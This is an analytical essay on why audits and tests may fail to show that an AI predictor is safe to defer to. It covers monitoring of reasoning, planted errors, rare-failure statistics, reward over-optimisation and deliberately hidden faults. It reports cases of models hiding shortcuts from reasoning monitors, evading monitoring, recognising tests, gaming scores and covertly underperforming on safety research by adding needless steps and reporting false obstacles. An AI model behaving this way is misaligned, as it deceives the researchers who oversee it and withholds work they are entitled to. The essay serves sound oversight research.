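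Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these are shares of all the shortcuts it took, a monitor that relied on the model's admissions could have caught at most 89% before and 64% afterwards. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

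Written reasoning is an imperfect guide even without such a penalty. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Google's safety documents and notes that the released model can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

### A review of one company's evidence

The same reasoning applies to much larger claims than the accuracy of a payment predictor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Misalignment here means goals or tendencies that a model's developers did not intend. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, an analysis of how it trained the current models and an assessment of their behaviour. It also lists ways this evidence could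 mislead. For example, the models might be better at covert action, or recognise that they are being tested more often, than Anthropic thinks.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess is that Anthropic is right that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and is not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

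In terms of Bayes' rule, METR doubts that d is high enough for the lack of alarming findings to be strong evidence. Its agreement is based on separate evidence about what the models can do, which will weaken as they become more capable. After reading passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

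METR's own ability to find errors was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say Anthropic made no redactions and none of their conclusions changed.

### Planting known errors

A defender of deference can reply that detection power can be measured by mixing known errors in with the ordinary cases, without telling the overseer which they are, and counting how many she catches. Suppose a colleague plants 40 wrong predictions in the manager's queue and she flags 20 of them. Her detection power on these errors is then about 50%, with a plausible range of about 34% to 66%. Even at the bottom of this range, a clean audit of 200 real predictions would make the predictor 97% likely to be faultless, so a modest test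 is enough to account for ordinary sampling error.

The greater danger is that the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. If the manager catches 50% of planted errors but only 2% of real ones, she will think the predictor is 99% likely to be faultless when she should think it 55% likely. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because whoever plants an error has to know it is one, while the errors left in a well-tested predictor are those nobody has noticed. Anthropic's automated reviewer likewise caught a larger share of the artificial cases than of the real ones, though the two sets involved different kinds of action.

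The people who plant errors may also misjudge how hard the errors are to catch. Dissanayake and colleagues tried out their tasks beforehand and saw no sign that participants would fix 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Planting errors can also put people on their guard. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and one said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although practice may explain some of the increase. A manager who knows that her queue contains planted errors may be more vigilant during the test than in the months after it.

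Using known, real errors avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, so it had no chance of detecting incidents there. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

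Finding all four incidents again is useful evidence about the second search, because a search with a 50% chance of catching each one would have found all four only 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it widened the search, and all of them came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so the reviewer and the models it reviewed may have shared blind spots. The result shows that the search was good at finding incidents like those four, but it is weaker evidence that the search would find different ones.

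Testing a reviewer is even harder when the judgement has no ground truth. The charity could take a budget that the trustees have already considered at length, alter the prediction and see whether a reviewer notices that it no longer matches the trustees' conclusion. This would measure how well the reviewer detects differences between M and J. But nobody can plant a known error in J itself without an independent way of knowing the right budget.

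The manager can at least include her doubts about the planted errors in the calculation. Suppose she thinks a faulty predictor has a 20% chance of making only errors she cannot recognise. A faulty predictor would then pass her audit at least 20% of the time, however many cases she examined. If she started from even odds, a clean audit could make her at most 1/1.2, or about 83%, confident that the predictor is faultless. Phoning the suppliers behind a random sample of payments could raise that limit, because the calls might expose errors she would never recognise from the invoices.

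## Accurate on average, wrong in rare cases that matter

Even an overseer who recognises every error she sees may not learn enough from an audit. Suppose the finance manager finds that the payment predictor is wrong about one payment in 1,000. She then has good reason to trust it with a typical invoice, but she can infer almost nothing from this error rate about how it handles critical cases, where a mistake would do severe or irreversible harm.

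### The frequency bound

If a share f of all cases is critical, then

mean error = f × (mean error in critical cases) + (1 − f) × (mean error in other cases)

Only the size of an error counts here, so neither term can be negative. Dropping the last term and dividing by f gives an upper limit:

mean error in critical cases ≤ (mean error) / f

A predictor's average error in critical cases can be at most its overall average error divided by the share of cases that are critical. If the overall average is 0.001 and one case in 10,000 is critical, that limit is 10. The error in a yes-or-no decision can't exceed 1, so the limit rules out nothing. Among a million payments, the predictor makes 1,000 errors and 100 payments are critical. It could get all 100 wrong and still be right about 99.91% of the others. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% in the critical cases, the overall error rate would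 have to be at most one in 100,000, which is 100 times lower than this predictor's.

This is the worst case. If the errors fell at random, the predictor would probably get all 100 critical payments right. But critical cases may well be harder than average, partly because its training data contains so few of them. A random training set of 10,000 payments has a 37% chance of containing none.

Training also puts little weight on these rare cases. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that developers train models to reduce their average error, and that the resulting models can still behave very badly on very rare inputs. Correcting all 100 of the payment predictor's critical errors would lower its error rate from 0.1% to 0.09%, the same gain as correcting any other 100 errors.

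### Weighting errors by harm

The obvious remedy is to count each error by the harm it does. Suppose an ordinary error costs the company €20 and a critical one costs €100,000. Two predictors each handle the same million payments:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary payments | 950 | 2,999 |
| Errors on critical payments | 50 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
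| Total cost of errors | €5,019,000 | €159,980 |

A makes a third as many errors as B but costs the company about 31 times as much. The exact costs hardly matter, because B is better whenever a critical error costs more than about 42 times as much as an ordinary one.

This is hard to measure. An auditor who checks 10,000 random payments should expect to find 10 errors by A, 30 by B and only one critical payment, so A will probably look better. If the manager can identify the critical payments in advance, for instance by their size, she can check all 100 of them. But some critical payments look routine. For example, approving a €39 invoice with new bank details might send that payment and every later one to a fraudster.

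### The hundred-round case

Rare errors can also build up over a long series of decisions. Yudkowsky worried that the pseudo-genie might never predict a vital remark that a person would make at least once in 100 rounds of commands. In any single round, the most likely prediction is that the person won't make the remark, but omitting it from all 100 rounds leads to catastrophe.

Suppose the chance is exactly 1% in each round, independently of the others. A predictor that always gives the likeliest answer predicts silence every time and is right in 99% of rounds. The chance that a real person speaks at least once is

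1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For the predictor, it is zero.

A predictor could instead sample its answers, producing the remark at random in 1% of rounds. Like the person, it would then have a 63% chance of speaking at least once in 100 rounds. But it would usually speak in different rounds, so it would match the person in only 98.02% of them (0.99² + 0.01²). A developer who chose between the two predictors by how often they matched the person would choose the one that never speaks. But sampling also reproduces people's random lapses, which Goldberg's models of psychologists had gained accuracy by removing.

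Sampling also needs accurate probabilities. If the predictor assigns a remark a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, it is off by less than one percentage point in each round, but it will produce at least one remark in 100 rounds only about 10% of the time.

The third option is to report the probability and let the system decide what to do. If asking the person costs €5 and missing a remark costs €10,000, a 1% chance of a remark means an expected loss of €100, so the system should ask. But if every round has the same 1% chance, the system should ask the person every time. A better predictor might give two rounds in 100 a 50% chance and the other 98 almost none. The system would then need to ask only twice, although the average chance would still be 1%.

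Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply to his example. If the rounds are independent, a real person stays silent through all 100 rounds 37% of the time, so a genie that consults a real person isn't safe either. That genie is safe only if the person almost always speaks at some point, so the chance of speaking must rise as the silent rounds pass. By the 100th round that chance should be very high, and predicting silence would be a large and obvious error.

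For example, suppose the person will speak exactly once, in one of 100 rounds chosen at random. The chance that they speak is 1% in the first round. If they are still silent, it rises to 2% in round 51 and 100% in round 100. A predictor that accounted for this would include the remark by the last round, even if it always gave the most likely answer.

Yudkowsky had two answers. First, a predictor that only partially understands people might well make this kind of error, because it could predict individual rounds very well without learning how a long silence changes what a person will do. Second, there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones. Suppose the chance of speaking rises to 10% and stays there. A real person would then have a 99.5% chance of speaking within the next 50 rounds, but silence would still be the most likely answer in every round.

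The second answer works against a predictor that always gives the most likely answer, but not against one that samples from accurate probabilities. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the predictor's probabilities are accurate.

Yudkowsky also considered a person who checks for a problem from ten different angles, with a 40% chance of catching it each time. A predictor could reasonably predict a miss at every check, but if the checks were independent, the person would catch the problem at least once 99.4% of the time. He thought this exact case unlikely, because people who miss a problem at one check tend to miss it at the others. If the predictor could cause a catastrophe this way, the real person would probably fail somewhere as well.

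### How many tests a rare failure needs

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a predictor fails, but showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This is 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials with no observed failure, or six million if the overseer detects only half of the failures.

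*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to safety tests of AI models. If a model produces no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. The largest prompt set in the review has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on a common test of 313 prompts.

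These numbers are small next to the number of cases an automated overseer would handle. If Christiano's random consultations covered one in 100,000 euro-area payments, it would take nearly two years to reach three million consultations. At an hour each, they would take more than 1,600 person-years of work. A misprediction rate of one in a million would still mean about 83,500 mispredicted payments every half-year.

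Engineers met this problem long ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In a classic 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the system just met that standard, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies would cut the average wait to 114 years.

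Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the standard, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

The need to check answers limits how quickly a predictor of human judgements can be tested, even though a computer can run through years of cases in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that speed helps for a system that receives few inputs. If the system receives one a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But they point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Checking takes much longer when the correct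 answer is a person's considered judgement.

The second paper asks what to expect from a system that has never failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that for an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance of surviving a further time t after a time t₀ without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. By the same reasoning, a predictor that has handled three million payments without error, about as many as the euro area makes in ten minutes, has an even chance of doing the same with the next three million.

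An observer with good reason to trust the system from the start can be more confident, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such reasons are usually strong enough. Suppose a company's methods have produced ten reliable systems out of ten. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next system only an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable. Repairs are also a problem because each can introduce a new fault, and the main way to rule that out is another long run without failures. Retraining a predictor creates the same problem, since it may change any of the forecasts.

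None of this shows that people are more reliable, since nobody has tested the finance manager on three million payments either. A few thousand tests may be enough where the worst error costs €39. The argument applies to critical cases, where a clean test record doesn't prove that the predictor is safe enough to defer to.

### Estimating failures that no test has shown

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a failure without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center asked how often random text from a given source would lead each of three very small language models to choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They selected tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times,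 so ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

One way to estimate the rate of a rare failure is importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the failure more likely and then corrects for oversampling them. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million ordinary inputs. If a tester samples failure-prone inputs 10,000 times as often as they occur in ordinary use and sees a failure in 1% of trials, each failure counts as 1/10,000 of one. The estimated failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

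The other approach fits a statistical pattern to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to activity that would produce the rare token. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling worked best for Wu and Hilton, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be practically impossible even when the failure's probability is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that failures worth worrying about usually involve long stretches of text or actions, not one token.

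The choice between these estimates should also take harm into account, because underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. Wu and Hilton's measure gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 to one that is ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method on the same three models. It divides a rare event into stages, much as a one-in-a-million chance can be split into six successive steps with a 10% chance each. When they penalised both kinds of error about equally, the new method was more accurate than the best earlier extrapolation method on two of the models and about as accurate on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the earlier method scored better because it tends to overestimate.

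Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them by using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. As in the hundred-round case, the model's most likely answer does not show what it will eventually say.

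To estimate such probabilities, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered, less safe version of each model and corrected for the difference. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, generally using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. The estimates were very sensitive to the wording of a request. One innocent-looking paraphrase raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and the AI model it uses to recognise harmful answers sometimes makes mistakes.

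Two newer methods are meant to make the search easier. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) trains a model towards the failure without examples of it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and concentrates sampling on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

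In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They measure how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. From the ten highest probabilities, they extrapolate how the highest would rise with more requests. They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000.

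The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecasts. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. For instance, 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, which fails if people adapt their requests to the model.

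OpenAI uses real conversations to make its tests more representative. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model in place of the old one and counting how often the new model misbehaves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared these forecasts with what happened after release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of difficult prompts. An agent's use of tools was the hardest behaviour to simulate, because it depends on files and network services outside the conversation. The method also counts failures in a sample, so the 3/n rule still limits what it can show about the rarest ones.

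To apply any of these methods to the payment predictor, we would need a way to recognise its failures. A harmful answer is often plain from its text, so another model can check thousands of them. But recognising a misprediction requires the manager's considered judgement, which takes her five hours per case, so even 500 samples would take 2,500 hours. The estimate would also cover only failures that arise by chance, not those found by someone searching for a payment that the predictor will wrongly approve.

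## Errors concentrated by selection or by intent

Testing a predictor on ordinary cases measures its errors on those cases. In use, though, the forecasts people act on, or the cases the predictor receives, are often selected. That selection can favor cases where the predictor is wrong, even when nobody intends it to.

### Choosing the highest forecast

Suppose the finance manager has ten proposals for saving money. A model forecasts how much each would save compared with a typical proposal, in thousands of euros. The true savings and the model's noise both have variance 1, as in the noisy repair estimates. She picks the proposal with the highest forecast. On average, its forecast is 2.18 and its true saving is 1.09.

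The forecasts have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of ten normally distributed numbers is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of ten forecasts is therefore on average about 2.18 above the mean (1.54 × 1.41), and half of that is noise.

Before she chose, she had no reason to think any of the ten forecasts was too high rather than too low. But a proposal is more likely to rank first if its forecast is too high, so she should expect the winning forecast to be an overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased.

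The gap grows with the number of proposals:

| Proposals | Average top forecast | Average true value of that proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The last column also rises, so she still gains by considering more proposals. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the estimate of the outcome is bad, not the decision. One of its readers compares this with the "winner's curse" in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job.

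The disappointment is largest when the options are hard to tell apart. With three equally good options, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which gave 0.22 and 0.05 instead of 0.54 and 0.21.

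Their remedy is to adjust each estimate for its noise before comparing options. Here the manager should halve every forecast. The top proposal stays the same, but she now expects it to save 1.09, which is right on average. If some forecasts are noisier than others, the adjustment can also change which proposal ranks first. Suppose one proposal has a forecast of 3 with a noise variance of 3, and another has a forecast of 2 with a noise variance of 1. The adjusted forecasts are 0.75 and 1, so she should choose the second.

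The adjustment works because it restores condition (c), under which she expects no error even after seeing the forecasts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a version of this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If each forecast is the best estimate given the data, then any way of choosing among the options, however aggressive, yields outcomes that match the forecasts on average. Meeting (c) therefore prevents the optimizer's curse, which can still occur when a predictor's errors merely average zero.

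The proof assumes that the set of options carries no information about how good they are. This is reasonable if the manager's colleagues send in whatever ideas they have, but it fails if a fraudster wrote all the proposals.

Selection can also inflate the measured accuracy of the predictor itself. Suppose a company tests 20 predictors on 100 invoices each, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. The best score will be about 95% on average, but the predictor that earned it will still be right about 90% of the time in use. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar drop in a language model that judged the work of coding agents. The developers adjusted the judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set.

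### Searching for approval

The manager's ten proposals existed before the model saw them. A search that generates proposals until one gets approved is a more serious problem. Suppose the payment predictor wrongly approves 1% of fake invoices. A fraudster who sends one fake has a 1% chance of success. If the fraudster has a copy of the predictor and can try 500 different fakes on it, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will pass, and the fraudster can send that one. The predictor still wrongly approves only 1% of random fakes, but it approves close to 100% of the fakes it actually receives.

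Better prediction might stop the fraudster, but not the search that Yudkowsky feared, which finds a deadly proposal that people really would approve by mistake. He expected that, as they argued over this, Christiano would keep adding safeguards and Yudkowsky would keep finding deadly proposals that got past them.

Christiano's reply concerned the pseudo-genie and his suggested classifier, which would flag instructions that a person might object to. The classifier would check forecasts of what a person would say, and nothing would have searched for instructions that it fails to flag. He agreed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid being flagged, but thought that such optimisation should never happen.

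Carey's contrast between sampling and optimising implies that this reply works for a system that only forecasts but not for Arthur. The reply also depends on whether other systems are searching for what people will approve. Christiano expects people to use AI systems when they decide what to ask for. If one of those systems looks for the advice its user is most likely to accept, that search will already have shaped the user's instructions, and an accurate forecast will reproduce them.

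### A network that imitated its overseer

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of an agent learning under a predictor's supervision. A person first watched an AI agent learn to play Atari video games for four and a half hours, checking every frame and blocking any move that would cause a catastrophe, as the researchers had defined it. The researchers then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over while the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

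The researchers set the Blocker's threshold aiming to catch every catastrophic move, even if it sometimes blocked harmless ones, and then let the agent train against it.

A catastrophe meant moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level, it cut the death rate from about 5,000 per million frames to about 100.

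Saunders and colleagues report that the Blocker network for Road Runner was not robust to an adversarial agent, which found cases where the network failed. The agent did not need to understand the Blocker to find them. An agent that learns by trial and error tries many moves, and if a harmful one gets through and raises its score, it makes that move more often.

The Pong network kept working even against an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The difference may be that the overseer's rule in Pong was simple. "Too near the bottom" depends on one position on the screen, so a network can learn it almost completely from a few hours of examples. Road Runner has many ways to die, and a few hours of examples are less likely to cover them all. The considered judgements that Christiano wants to predict are surely more like Road Runner than Pong.

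### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers of language models run a similar experiment whenever they train on human feedback. They collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, train a "reward model" to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such a search can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

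At first both scores rose. As the search continued, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. When the search consisted of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the change in the gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the search has moved from the language model's usual answers. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with n, reaching zero takes much more search than reaching the peak. If the gain peaked at the best of 10 answers, it would fall to zero at the best of about 740.

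The optimizer's curse alone does not explain the fall. In the table of savings proposals, the true value kept rising with the number of options, and Gao and colleagues show that it always does when the noise is ordinary and independent. They think the search mostly reached answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers in the training data are always better, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the search will produce answers that are far too long.

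*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise varies from answer to answer, but a bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, always shifts scores in the same direction, so training can keep adding more of whatever the judge is biased towards.

Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem in the 2022 experiments. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted one of the 2022 formulas to them. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model gamed its scoring in about 1–2% of test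 cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date*.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much search a given amount of data can support. In their model, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log N)

where K is the square of the distance d and N is the number of comparisons in the training data. Once K exceeds log N, further search cannot raise this limit and may do harm. More data raises it only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log N) by about 40%. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. When the gold model's judgements were free of noise, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the best gain that each amount of data allowed.

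This makes collecting more judgements, especially considered ones that take hours each, a less promising way to make a predictor safe to search against.

A search can exploit an error only if it comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates the danger before training starts by multiplying how often the language model produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the model produces such answers 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of them, 0.4% of all answers earn an undeserved reward. In the paper's set-up, that came to about one answer per training step, or 300 over the whole run. Training had exploited an earlier judge at roughly that level. The overseer can use this method to decide which errors to fix first, but only for kinds of bad answer she has already thought of.

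The experiments by Gao and by Aouad compare one model's score with another's. In the terms used for the payment predictor, they measure how search increases the gap between M, the predicted judgement, and J, the actual one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap between what people approve and what they really want, which their set-up cannot show. They also did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

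### Errors placed on purpose

A predictor may also make errors because somebody has tampered with it, or because its training has given it a goal that the errors serve. Random audits can then fail completely. Suppose the payment predictor gets 5% of cases wrong when it expects no check, and none when it recognises one. The manager audits 200 cases, never misses an error, and starts out thinking it equally likely that the predictor is faultless or faulty in this way. A clean result then means the following:

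| Chance that the predictor recognises a check | Chance that the faulty predictor passes | Probability that the predictor is faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 37% | 73% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, she would learn no more from auditing a million cases than from auditing 200. Even a predictor that never detects when it is being audited might be wrong only about payments to one particular account, and a random sample would probably miss those payments.

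The manager can partly solve this problem by letting the predictor decide every case as usual and choosing afterwards which ones to audit, so that nothing marks the audited cases when the predictor decides them. Christiano's counterfactual loop has this property as long as the predictor can't foresee the coin flip. But an audit of past decisions finds an error only after the money has gone, which is too late in critical cases, and it doesn't help with errors too rare to appear in the sample. Theoretical work also shows that no efficient test can find certain deliberately hidden faults.

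Models can more easily recognise tests that developers run before release. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation company Apollo Research, which had early access, therefore felt it could conclude little from its tests. A later version shows more signs of this awareness, according to OpenAI's safety documents, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning, mostly in tests where it was told to. Overall, however, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

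This makes good test results weaker evidence that the model behaves just as well when it thinks nobody is checking, but it doesn't show that the model behaves worse.

An overseer who suspects tampering can predict the direction of the errors without having found any. If a thief altered the payment predictor, it will wrongly approve payments to the thief. The manager then has a reason to check large payments to new accounts, even if past audits found no errors. The first premise of the argument for adopting predictions is that she can't anticipate the errors, and that premise is false in those cases.

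### Worse work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of a real model whose failures were concentrated in one kind of work. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary steps and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

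To test this, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site ITHome, explains that the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

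An average over all of Astra's work could easily have hidden this. If 5% of its tasks had been safety research, its overall completion rate would have been 15.7% instead of 16%.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's covert underperformance on safety research tasks. Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less in most of the sessions that first worried OpenAI's researchers, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In employees' everyday use, the reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says the 0.25% figure may be a lower bound.

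The gap seems to be connected with ethical doubts. ITHome reports how it changed as OpenAI removed different kinds of session from the comparison:

| Sessions included | Gap between the framings |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Some of the research tasks, such as training a model to evade monitoring, could look harmful out of context. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. Marcus Williams, whose comments Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse them openly. Neel Nanda objects that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

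OpenAI did not find the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One of the automated graders used in training tended to score covert withholding higher than an open refusal or a complete answer, but OpenAI could not establish that this caused the gap. It also suspected a particular set of training examples. Removing that set's effect from the finished model closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the examples alone explained it.

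The case does not show that Astra planned to deceive anyone. OpenAI searched a large number of reasoning records and found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it can't rule out motives that the model never wrote down. The practical effect may be similar either way. If the model does less than it could without saying so, a researcher could conclude that a promising method doesn't work.

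Astra was writing code in these tests, but the paired design would also suit a predictor. The finance manager could submit the same invoice twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the department that ordered the work. If the forecasts differ, she knows that at least one is wrong without spending five hours thinking about it. However, she would find only the patterns she thought to test. OpenAI knew which pattern to look for because its researchers had complained.

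## Whether accuracy in training lasts in deployment

Suppose the finance manager has tested the payment predictor on thousands of past invoices and can find no pattern in its errors. A year later, its errors may have a pattern she could find. The company may have begun receiving a new kind of invoice. The manager may have become stricter about which invoices she approves. Or suppliers may have noticed what the predictor approves and changed how they write their invoices.

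A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. How well earlier tests still indicate the model's accuracy depends on what has changed.

### What a test on past cases guarantees

The standard guarantee in machine learning assumes that past and future cases are independent random draws from the same source. Suppose a tester checks a finished predictor on n such cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

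true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If the predictor is wrong on 2% of 1,000 cases, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 5.9%. With 10,000 cases, the limit falls to 3.2%.

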